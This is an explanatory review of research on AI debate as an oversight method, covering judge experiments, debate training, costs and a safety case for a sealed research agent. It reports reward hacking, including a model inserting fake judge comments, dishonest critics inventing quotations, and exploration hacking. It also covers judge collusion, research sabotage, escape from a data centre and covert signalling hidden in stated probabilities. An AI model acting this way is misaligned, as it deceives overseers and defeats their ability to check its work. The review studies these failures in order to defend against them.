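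Elasky and colleagues found they could better predict which pairs gained by comparing how well the critic and the judge could each tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The critic was better at this than the judge in all three pairs that gained. In the other two, it was no better, so it could give the judge little help.

The judge also has to check what the critic says. If a critic claims that a program fails when the input is an empty list, for example, a careful judge works through the program with an empty list instead of just noting that the critic disagrees. The researchers reviewed correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B and found that it had worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The judges that benefited from debate kept checking almost every time.

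A developer could measure both on problems with known answers before relying on debate. But this explanation rests on only five pairs. In the two that gained nothing, the critic had no advantage and the judge also did less checking, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The gain also depends on the wording of the prompt. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair's gain fell by half because the judge did better with consultancy.

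Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. In the pairs that benefited, leaving out the rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round and three. On tasks like these, a developer who needs a single verdict could therefore save most of the cost of a longer debate by asking for one good critique.

### Expert science questions

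Jiang and colleagues tested debate on very hard multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; SuperGPQA, which covers 285 disciplines; and Humanity's Last Exam. Two expert models answered each question independently, and the researchers kept the 620 cases in which exactly one of them was right. The expert pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B.

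On average, the judges were right 19.6% of the time alone and 49.2% of the time after a five-turn debate. Exactly one of the two experts was right about each question, so a judge who picked an expert by tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time. The debates narrowed the choice to two answers, but on average they didn't help the judge choose between them.

Results varied widely around the average. When GPT-4o mini judged debates between one pair of experts, its accuracy was 69% on GPQA but only 33% on Humanity's Last Exam, below the 50% expected from guessing.

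Judges did better, at 57.0%, when they read a separate case from each expert and the experts never replied to each other. This method beat debate in eight of the 12 combinations of questions, experts and judges. Both methods showed the judge two opposing answers, so the exchange itself seems to have hurt the judges' performance. Jiang and colleagues suggest that, on the most complex questions, several turns of argument may have been too much for the judges to follow.

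Their own method was the most accurate, at 62.1%. The two experts look for the specific point on which they disagree, and either may adopt the other's answer. They agreed in the end at least 96% of the time. GPT-4o mini then accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it was hardly judging. Always choosing the better expert's answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, although a judge may not know which expert is better.

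This method assumes that both experts are trying to find the truth, so it can't directly replace debate. Two dishonest systems could agree on a lie, and the judge would almost certainly accept it. Even honest experts sometimes talked each other into an error. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 discussed questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the judges were right only about 38% of the time, compared with 57% when they read the experts' separate cases.

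Debate may have worked better on code because some objections to a program are easy to check. A judge who couldn't write a program can still follow one input through it. An objection about quantum chemistry may make sense only to someone who knows the subject. The judges in the science experiment were also much weaker than the experts. When Jiang and colleagues tried stronger judges with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, debate did slightly better than their own method.

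### Claims that people already have opinions about

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied judges who, unlike those in the reading experiments, had a reason to prefer one answer. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. They assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against the scientific literature, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks.

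Each judge gave an answer, took part in a three-round debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then answered again. The AI could draw on and cite relevant sources. The researchers collected 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
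| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Both groups improved by about seven percentage points with debate. Among judges with mainstream views, the difference between debate and consultancy was 15 points, but about half of that was because consultancy made these judges worse. Among sceptical judges, the difference was under five points and not statistically significant.

Consultancy did harm because the consultant was persuasive even when it was wrong. When it argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned that answer about half the time. In debates, the opponent gave judges a reason to resist. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of consultancies.

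A debate session took about 11 minutes, so one person would need around 18 hours to judge 100 claims and would get about seven more right than on first impression. Rahman and colleagues compared debate with first impressions and with consultancy, but neither comparison shows whether people would have done just as well by reading the sources for 11 minutes.

A debater may also try to exploit the judge's biases. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggested that debate might make weak judges worse in this way, and a recent experiment gives some support for this. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 297 people judged debates that the researchers had manipulated to favour one side through a cognitive bias. The 86 judges who reported the highest confidence were right less than half the time. Neither experience with debates nor familiarity with the bias in question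 made judges more accurate.

This complicates methods that rely on a judge's confidence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the best way to combine several judges' votes was to give more weight to confident ones. This rule would be risky if a debater could make judges confident by appealing to a bias.

### How large a gap in ability can debate bridge?

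Debate seems to work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not by too much. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, human judges gained substantially from debate. Of the AI models that judged without further conditioning, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate, possibly because its ability was too close to the debater's. Several open-source models that were worse at evaluating the arguments also became less accurate.

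This fits the 2024 results, in which both the weakest judge and the judge as capable as the debaters did worse with debate on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. It also limits how much we can infer about human judges from experiments with AI judges. An AI judge may already know the answer from training and be talked out of it during the debate, while a person who starts out unsure has more to gain. Panels of seven AI judges were not reliably better than panels of three.

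In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the gap in general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess, using scores from a website where people compare two models' answers. When two models are 400 points apart, people would be expected to prefer the weaker model's answer about one time in 11.

At this gap, they estimate that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time, which is barely better than chance, since a judge who guesses is right in half of all debates. Their estimates for the three other games in the study are between 9% and 14%, but a player who acts at random almost never wins those games, so debate's higher figure doesn't show that it works better.

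The estimate is also an extrapolation, because the ratings of the models in the study spanned only 274 points. Each of the four debate question sets contained just 20 questions. The estimate even allows for intermediate steps, in which a model that has passed supervision helps supervise a slightly stronger one.

More encouragingly, more capable models were better judges on three of the four question sets, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge. Engels and colleagues conclude that a system specialised in oversight might stay effective against very persuasive debaters. This would help if developers can keep improving an AI judge they trust, but less so if the judge is a person, whose ability doesn't increase with each new model.

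### Results by task, and what nobody has tested

| Task | Judge | Compared with | Result with debate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, text hidden from the judge | Four AI models | Judge alone, without the text | Better for three judges, no better for the weakest | Kenton and colleagues |
| Mathematics, logic, general knowledge and science, nothing hidden | Four AI models | Judge alone | Better for one judge, no clear difference for one, worse for two | Kenton and colleagues |
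| School mathematics, only some debaters have a calculator | GPT-4o mini | Judge alone and consultancy | Greater advantage for the truth | Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues |
| Grading contest programs | Three AI models | Consultancy | 7 to 14 points better for one judge, no gain for two | Elasky and colleagues |
| Grading grid puzzles | Two AI models | Consultancy | 14 and 16 points better | Elasky and colleagues |
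| Expert questions on which two AI models disagree | Two weak AI models | Separate cases from both experts | 49% right, compared with 57% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Claims about COVID-19 | 68 people | The judges' first answers | 70% right, compared with 63% | Rahman and colleagues |

All of these tasks are short questions whose answers the researchers already knew. In the table, only the COVID-19 claims were judged by people. None of these experiments shows whether a person can use a debate to grade a program they couldn't have written.

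The largest gap in the evidence is on long tasks done by AI agents. Suppose an agent spends two days training a model and reports that a new method improves it by 5%. A critic replies that some of the test questions were in the training data. The judge may have to search thousands of log entries to check this, and then decide whether it explains the whole 5%. The agent may also have left out an experiment that failed, so the most important evidence might be missing from the report.

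Elasky and colleagues want to use debate for work like this, including research ideas, experimental design and long-term planning. They hypothesize that a critic could point out a hidden assumption that the judge would have missed. Their programming problems had test cases that showed whether a solution was correct, but an agent's conclusions may have no such check.

Researchers could plant errors in an agent's finished work and see whether judges find them, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Engels and colleagues also studied a game in which AI models hid malicious behaviour in short programs, and they acknowledge that the behaviour was often obvious to people. Real attacks can spread across many files, and an honest mistake in a research project can be just as hard to trace.

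## Does training produce honest debaters, and at what cost?

The theorems about debate show that honesty wins at an equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing its strategy alone. In training, a model holds many debates, and a learning algorithm makes winning behaviour slightly more likely. The theorems don't guarantee that this process reaches the equilibrium.

The reward for honesty may be too small to detect. Suppose a protocol exposes a lie in only one debate out of 64, as in the earlier example with stable arguments at three levels. The algorithm compares eight debates on the same question, and Alice lies in four of them. She has a 94% chance of winning all eight, in which case the results give the algorithm no basis for favouring the honest debates.

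Training can also cycle through strategies without reaching an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time, but a player who keeps adapting to the opponent's latest habit moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The protocol by Li and colleagues should avoid this because each debater's best strategy doesn't depend on the opponent. The model still has to try that strategy before training can reinforce it.

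The real game may have a different equilibrium from the one in the theorem, because the proofs assume that the judge answers the last question correctly. If capital letters sway the judge, the best strategy may be to write in capital letters, and perfect training would then produce debaters who do so.

### Training on stories

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained versions of Claude 2 on 1,586 two-choice questions about QuALITY stories. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, couldn't see the stories. Earlier models at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. The algorithm rewarded the argument the judge preferred and penalised the other by the same amount.

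Radhakrishnan trained both the debaters and the judge, using the correct answers to train the judge. The debaters became more persuasive over 50 training steps, and the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. Each figure is an average over weaker and stronger debaters, so the gain mainly reflects the judge's training. Stronger debaters had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy.

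Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first gain from training the debaters themselves, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debater, the small open model Llama 3 8B, first learned to imitate transcripts of earlier debates and then debated copies of itself. At each turn, the program sampled two versions of a speech and played out the rest of the two-turn debate from each. Training then favoured the version that did better with the judge. Two rounds of this produced 15,024 comparisons between speeches.

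The paper reports that judge accuracy rose by four percentage points from around 75%, or about 17 more correct verdicts on the 433 test questions. The debaters were not given the correct answers during self-play, and the judge never trained on their transcripts.

The trained debaters also quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had before training. Consultants trained in a similar way quoted less and repeated themselves more, and this training did not make judges more accurate. However, when judges read separate cases from two consultants side by side, they were right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debate. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from seeing both sides, and rebuttals added little.

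These results don't show that training makes debaters honest. The researchers assigned every debater an answer, so half the speeches defended a wrong one. Training could make a debater better at defending its assigned answer but couldn't teach it to choose the right one.

### A failed test of prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play prover-estimator debate, in which one debater estimates how likely the other's subclaims are to be true. They started with a one-billion-parameter model and again used QuALITY questions. They conclude that the models settled into "degenerate strategies" that exploited the estimator or made the debate uninformative.

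The measurements show hardly any learning. The prover's behaviour stayed almost identical to the original model's, so it can't have learned to exploit the estimator. Its average reward was mostly negative, and the estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%.

The prover had few opportunities to learn. The smallest model trained for at most 100 iterations, and the prover was updated only every fifth iteration, or about 20 times. Guan and Hou also tried models with three and eight billion parameters, without clear improvement. The largest took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate by the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator kept giving probabilities near 50%, even though it could read the story.

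The experiment also departed from the game in the theorem:

- GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 answered the leaf questions in place of a person, and the resulting rewards were only weakly related to correctness.
- The estimator learned to match the AI models' labels for the subclaims. In the theorem, it tries to keep the prover's reward low.
- The prover earned part of its reward for reaching correct final answers, which the original rules don't reward directly.
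- The debates were shallow, and Guan and Hou didn't measure whether the prover's arguments were obfuscated.

Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, because the theorem's incentives don't give a learning algorithm a usable signal. That may be true, but a simpler explanation is that such small models can't divide an argument about a long story into sensible parts. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Guan and Hou list model size among the study's limitations and suggest training the estimator alone on well-formed subclaims before the two sides adapt to each other.

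### Better answers, dishonest critics

Two other training experiments in 2026 let the first debater choose its own answer. *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) used competition mathematics. A proposer solved a problem, a critic attacked the solution, and a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether the solution was valid. The proposer and critic were the same Qwen model with 30 billion parameters.

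The proposer became more accurate. It did better than a model trained with the same judge but no critic, though not as well as one trained on the correct answers. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In the longer debates, it first agreed that the solution looked correct and then called it incorrect in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

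The proposer may have kept improving because the algorithm compared the proposer's attempts at the same problem with one another. If the judge rejects most solutions but rejects the correct ones slightly less often, correct solutions still earn above-average rewards. Wells and colleagues describe the results as preliminary because they come from a single random seed and the team spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the comparison.

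*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment at Google DeepMind. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge provides the rewards. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in how the judge assigns rewards. The debaters were copies of a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and the judge was the weaker Flash Lite. One debater, Alice, solved a mathematics problem, and the other, Bob, criticised her solution. Alice's reward was the share of eight judge votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest.

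| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. Its effect after accuracy peaked matters more in practice. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob, and by 30% of the way through training she did this in about 90% of her solutions. With a critic, her accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked on tasks without known answers, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer to use.

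Kenton and colleagues also looked for circling by pitting versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training against each other, and found no clear sign of it. Both debaters improved at first, but Bob seemed to stop improving after roughly a quarter of the training and Alice after about 40%.

But Bob didn't become honest. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge, and another told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. After training, he behaved the same way under both, seldom admitting that a solution was correct and often raising trivial objections. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution.

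The method's success also depended on a limit of 50 to 150 words for Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without this limit, Bob wrote much longer critiques and won almost every debate. Accuracy collapsed in these runs, according to a companion post with the same title by Brown-Cohen and Kenton. But the limit also stops Bob from explaining a subtle error at length, so it may hide some of the flaws he is supposed to find.

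Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't consider a dishonest Bob a failure in itself, because they keep only Alice's first answer when they deploy the model. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth. On this view, training only needs to make Alice trustworthy. The judge must still be able to tell real flaws from invented ones, or Alice will learn to avoid whatever Bob can attack most easily.

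Training Bob to be both persuasive and truthful proved hard in a separate test. He learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded him for correct classifications, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy or that it too rarely changed its verdict.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that critics that didn't learn alongside Alice were no more helpful than no critic. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, got a different result on ten programming problems, where they imitated training by sampling up to 20 responses and selecting the best. Adding a critic made the selected programs more accurate, but optimising the critic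 as well brought no statistically significant gain. Ten problems are too few to settle the question, and selecting among responses can't produce behaviour that the original model would almost never show.

Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of honesty. A model that solves more mathematics problems might still hide a failed experiment if reporting it would lower its reward. Kenton and colleagues came closer to testing honesty by telling Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as before. They call this a relatively mild test, because a dishonest habit learned in training may be harder for further training to overcome than an instruction in a prompt.

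### Criticising the criticism

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a possible remedy for invented flaws. In this system from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one model writes a mathematical proof and a verifier looks for problems in it. A further check, called meta-verification, examines whether those problems are real. This greatly reduced the number of invented flaws. The proof writer also learned to find and fix problems in its own work before submitting it.

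Li and colleagues call this method "debate-like". Like debate, it assumes that a specific criticism is easier to check than a whole proof. But DeepSeek trained the verifier to be accurate rather than to win, as a debater would be. There is no weaker judge choosing between two opponents, and one side's gain isn't the other's loss. The method shows that criticism of criticism is useful in training, but it doesn't test whether competition makes debaters honest.

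Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, and having both sides submit their final statements at the same time so that the critic no longer has the last word. They don't know whether these changes would solve the problem or only lead the critic to subtler tricks.

### The bill for one training run

Wells and colleagues give the most detailed account of the resources used in training. Each training step included eight debates on each of 64 problems, or 512 in total. A debate included the proposer's solution and rebuttal, two statements by the critic and some private reasoning by both. The estimates below assume that each of these texts reached its maximum length of 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

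| | One debate | One step | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debates | 1 | 512 | 51,200 |
| Tokens the models read | 10,000 | 5 million | 500 million |
| Tokens the models write | 4,500 | 2 million | 230 million |
| Tokens used to update the debaters | 8,000 | 4 million | 400 million |
| Estimated cost | half a cent | $2.50 | $250 |

Researchers need many such runs. Comparing four versions of a protocol, with three runs each, would cost about $3,000, and Wells and colleagues estimate that using a larger or newer model could easily cost ten times as much.

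Training with debate also takes longer than training with a judge alone. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, because the rest trained Bob. The researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two sides stable. Alice and Bob shared one set of weights, which may have made them interfere with each other's learning, but separate weights would have doubled the memory needed.

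The costs would be far higher for AI agents, whose attempts at a single task can run to millions of tokens. If each of the 512 proposals in a step were a million tokens long, a step would cost about $400 at the same prices, and 100 steps would cost about $40,000. This estimate covers writing the proposals, having the critic read them once and updating the proposer, but not the judge's reading.

On short tasks, human judges would cost much more than the computation. At five minutes per verdict, judging 51,200 debates would take one person about two years of full-time work. At $30 an hour, the verdicts would cost about $128,000, roughly 500 times as much as the computation.

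### Replacing the human judge

Developers can avoid most of this human work by collecting a limited number of human verdicts and training a model to predict them. Arnesen and colleagues trained GPT-4-Turbo this way, using verdicts from two of the earlier QuALITY experiments. The model then supplied all of the roughly 20,000 verdicts on complete debates that their self-play required. People would have needed about 3,000 hours at nine minutes per verdict, roughly the average in the 2024 study by Khan and colleagues.

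The extra training made the judge more accurate and its confidence more realistic. Before the training, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. A model without such training can also be a poor substitute for human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debates that helped human judges didn't reliably help AI judges.

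A learned judge copies some human mistakes and adds its own. Its predictions may be wrong on kinds of debate it wasn't trained on. For example, the judge in the self-play study was trained on transcripts by people and stronger models. At first, it sided with the small model's consultant only 36% of the time, possibly because that style of argument was unfamiliar.

Training makes a learned judge's errors worse because debaters learn to exploit them. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 95% of ordinary debates but usually accepts any criticism written in capital letters. Such criticisms may be rare at first, so the flaw barely lowers the average. Once debaters learn the trick, they use it in almost every debate, and the 95% figure is no longer a good estimate of how often the judge agrees with people.

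A trick like this also seems to carry over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill, which is more specific to each problem. Kenton and colleagues found evidence for this when they trained models on a fifth of their problems. Models trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones, but the gap was smaller for models trained to convince a judge.

Developers can look for new errors in the learned judge by regularly asking people to judge a random sample of recent debates. If the judge agrees with people about 90% of the time, 400 human verdicts are enough to measure that rate to within three percentage points. Ten such checks during a run would take about 330 hours at five minutes per verdict, compared with 4,300 hours for judging every debate. Developers can also use the new verdicts to retrain the judge. But these checks only compare the judge with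 people, so they can't reveal a trick that fools both.

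## Where could debate work as a safety check?

A company that trains an AI agent through debate still needs a reason to trust it with real work. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that might provide one. A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people can safely use a system for a given purpose and in a given place.

The setting is narrow. One copy of the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a research question, let it run for about 12 hours and receive something like a research paper, replacing one or two weeks of human work. They then reset the data centre and question a second copy of the agent, which can't run code. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

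### What the safety case assumes

In UK AISI's summary of the argument, debate combined with good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments and an exploration guarantee should produce a reward that matches what the developers want. Continued training should then keep the agent's behaviour in line with that reward, at least where a few mistakes are acceptable.

Human input is good if people usually answer the leaf questions correctly and don't share systematic errors. The plan uses an AI model to predict their answers, so this model must be accurate too. Developers could test both the people and the model on mathematics problems with known answers, but the results might not carry over to research questions. The model could also deliberately misreport what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the agent it is judging. Buhl and colleagues propose tests to show that the model isn't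 capable of such deception, but they don't know whether very capable judge models would pass. They expect human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

The debate protocol must prevent debaters from winning with obfuscated arguments. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which works only for stable arguments, as does the newer protocol by Li and colleagues. In prover-estimator debate, a debater can also still define a word differently in different subclaims. Questioning copies of a debater addresses this problem, and Buhl and colleagues hope someone will combine the two methods.

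An exploration guarantee is evidence that the model isn't holding back from behaviour that would earn more reward, a problem researchers call exploration hacking. Training can reinforce only what the model tries. Suppose Bob knows an objection that would defeat Alice but never raises it. He is never rewarded for it, so training doesn't teach him to use it. The developers see two debaters who have stopped improving, just as they would if training had succeeded.

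Developers could test whether Alice is holding back by freezing her and continuing to train Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, Buhl and colleagues would take this as evidence that she wasn't. But Bob may be a copy of the same model and could be holding back too. Developers could also sample many answers from a weaker model they trust and check that the trained model does at least as well as the best of them. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get a robust guarantee and call this a major gap. The approach is attractive because developers only have to detect missed rewards, not bad intentions. But it helps only if the reward is right, since a model that explores thoroughly under a flawed reward will find more ways to fool the judge.

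After deployment, the agent may meet unfamiliar tasks, or it may have behaved well in training only because it was being trained. The plan therefore continues training the agent while it works. Longer intervals between updates allow more errors before a correction. If the company retrains after every 1,000 decisions and a new kind of task raises the error rate from 1% to 20%, the agent makes about 200 errors before the first correction.

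The argument is sound only if all these premises are true. If there were five independent premises, including the claim that the setting tolerates some errors, and each had a 90% chance of being true, the argument would have only a 59% chance of being sound. Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that AI researchers tend to write safety cases after development to justify a system, whereas engineers in industries with a long history of safety cases use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch partly escapes this criticism because it covers both training and deployment. But it names only three hazards (sabotaged research, malicious code in the agent's output and the agent's escape) and works through just the first.

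### A 1% error rate over 10,000 decisions

If all the premises about training hold and the agent is wrong in at most 1% of its decisions, it could make up to 100 errors over 10,000 decisions. If the agent is choosing settings for experiments and each error wastes at most $50 of computing time, the total loss is at most $5,000, which a company can easily accept. But if a single bad decision could let the agent copy itself to an outside server, a 1% error rate is too high.

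Buhl and colleagues therefore ask how many bad actions the agent would need to cause an unacceptable outcome. They treat each error as if a hostile agent had chosen it. If the error rate limits an agent to 100 bad decisions, it can't sabotage a paper when that takes 150, but the limit offers no protection when sabotage takes only 50.

The limit also has to hold within each run of the data centre, because an average of 1% over 100 runs would permit one run in which every decision is bad. The plan therefore resets the data centre between runs and requires that the agent can't coordinate across them.

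If one error is enough to cause a disaster, the agent has to be far more reliable. To keep the chance of any error in 10,000 decisions below 1%, its error rate must be about one in a million. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take around three million decisions without an error. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 125 years of full-time work. A serious error might also occur only in a rare situation that the tests never include.

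Buhl and colleagues, following Christiano, define a low-stakes setting as one where a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. To apply this definition, developers multiply the most damage one decision can do by the number of decisions between retrainings, and compare the result with the total value at stake. If an error can cost at most $50 and the agent makes 1,000 decisions between retrainings, it can do at most $50,000 of damage. If an agent controls a power grid, one decision could do more damage than is acceptable. Continued training doesn't prevent that damage, because the company can correct the agent only after an error.

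For high-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues suggest that the agent could propose several actions and debate them before taking any. If 1% of the proposals are bad and the debates catch 90% of these, the error rate falls to 0.1%, which is still ten errors in 10,000 decisions. They also suggest that people may make fewer mistakes when the consequences are severe, so the remaining errors could be mostly harmless. They are far from confident in these ideas.

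Even the research setting may be riskier than it looks. The agent can affect the world only through what it sends out of the data centre, but a false paper could persuade a company that a dangerous model is safe. Resetting the data centre wouldn't undo the damage from what people did with that result. The isolation could also fail. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involving models that the companies had not publicly deployed.

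Researchers disagree about whether work of this kind can scale to much more capable systems. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the sketch, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky publicly discussed scalable oversight in August 2026. According to the *Transcript* by gustaf (2026), Yudkowsky said he did not expect current human institutions to be able to align superhuman AI, and Irving strongly disagreed.

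### Correct verdicts that reveal too much

A debate can do harm even when its verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and one debater, Alice, can prove it in many ways. She chooses evidence that also suggests the owner neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. Everything she says is accurate, but she has chosen what the judge comes to believe about the owner.

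A debater can reveal a secret without intending to. In the paper's simplest example, a program has to find one marked entry in a list. One half of the list contains three quarters of the marked entries, and which half that is should stay secret. If the program returns a marked entry at random, the entry comes from that half three times out of four, so every answer is correct but also gives a clue to the secret.

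In the 2023 protocol for noisy human judgement, Alice states a probability at every step. The judge has to tolerate small errors in these numbers, so Alice can hide a message in them. She raises every probability slightly to signal "yes" and lowers them slightly to signal "no".

With the published constants and K = 1, she can shift each probability by up to 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. This changes her chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. The information she reveals grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until she has revealed the whole secret. At a shift of 1/2,400, this product reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so this gives only a rough idea of the scale.

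A partial remedy is to let Bob also object when Alice's recent probabilities are all off in the same direction. A deliberate shift becomes easier to detect over many steps because random errors largely cancel out. If Bob can compare the last 256 steps, a shift of 1/2,400 makes Alice lose at least 149 debates out of 150, while an honest Alice with a correct claim still wins at least 60%. The judge has to check more steps to rule on such an objection.

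The researchers say this limits only the strategy they studied and doesn't make the transcript confidential. For example, Alice could raise her numbers on even steps and lower them on odd ones, and the average would look normal. Their results are theorems about a model of debate, and they didn't test whether language models do anything like this.

For the research agent, transcripts are therefore another way for information to leave the sealed data centre. A company could keep debates short or restrict who reads the transcripts, but restricting readers leaves fewer people who might notice an error.

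### Rewards, checks and audits

A company could use debate to produce training rewards, to check answers before anyone relies on them, or to audit a sample of finished work. Different people bear the costs of these three uses, and at different times.

| Use | Who pays | Delay | Cost of wrongly rejecting a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | The developer, for each training run | None for users, but training takes longer | A misleading reward |
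| Check before acceptance | Whoever needs the answer, every time | At least one debate and one verdict | Repeating or losing the work |
| Audit of a sample | The company or an outside auditor, for the sampled share | None before use, but errors surface late | An unnecessary investigation |

During training, wrong rejections matter much only if they are consistent. For example, if the judge usually rejects "the evidence is insufficient", the model learns to stop admitting ignorance. The judge would probably be an AI model. Kenton and colleagues expect that developers may use the previous generation of a model to judge the next, which would keep the gap in ability fairly small. In their experiment, a rebuttal by Alice helped only when they had deliberately weakened the judge, so developers with a reasonably good judge may be able to skip that extra turn.

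Checking work before accepting it can catch an error before it does harm, but people can't check every step. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions in a 12-hour run makes one about every four seconds. If a person spent five minutes judging each decision, judging them all would take 833 hours. People can more easily judge the finished paper. As in the earlier example, suppose the paper must pass ten debates, each of which wrongly rejects a sound paper 5% of the time. The data centre then runs for about 20 hours on average for each sound paper that passes, instead of 12.

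Repeated attempts also weaken the check. If each version of a false paper has a 1% chance of passing, an agent that can submit 50 versions has about a 39% chance of getting one through. A company that lets the agent try again should count the attempts and examine why earlier versions failed.

Audits cost least because most of the work goes into use without a debate. They suit work that a company can undo, such as a code change. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes a more targeted version, in which a cheap monitor reads everything and passes only suspicious or unclear cases to a more expensive method such as debate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 decisions are bad, and the monitor flags 300 decisions, including 80 of the bad ones. People would then spend 25 hours judging 300 debates, instead of 833 hours judging a debate on every decision. The other 20 bad decisions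 would never reach a debate, so even a perfect judge couldn't catch them.

Debates check the work but don't ensure that anyone understands it. Bodkin and colleagues propose an audit to test understanding, in which independent auditors select a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they can't, development of that piece stops until they can. A company could use both checks, since a program may be correct even if none of its staff know how it works.

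### A budget for half a million lines of code

In July 2026, Jarred Sumner described the port of 535,496 lines of code in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Bun is a program for running JavaScript, and Rust is a programming language. How much human time would it take to check AI work of this size? The following budget uses only the number of lines from that project. The rest are assumptions, not measurements:

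- An engineer reads 200 lines an hour and costs $100 an hour.
- The code divides into 5,355 pieces of about 100 lines each, and 1% of them (about 54) contain a serious error.
- In each debate, a critic may name one flaw in one piece. An engineer needs ten minutes to judge it, and the computation costs $1.
- If a piece contains an error, a full reading finds it 75% of the time, and so does a debate.
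- Debates wrongly condemn 5% of sound pieces. An engineer reads every condemned piece in full, which takes half an hour.

To have a 99% chance of finding at least one error, the company must sample 612 pieces.

| Method | Human time | Total cost | Faulty pieces it leaves | Chance of finding a single planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers read everything | 2,677 hours | $268,000 | 13 | 75% |
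| Debate on every piece | 1,045 hours | $110,000 | 13 | 75% |
| Engineers read 612 pieces | 306 hours | $31,000 | 49 | 9% |
| Debate on 612 pieces | 119 hours | $13,000 | 49 | 9% |

The sampled debates take less than a twentieth of the time of a full review, but most of this saving comes from sampling. Reading only 612 pieces cuts the work from 2,677 hours to 306, and debate cuts it to 119.

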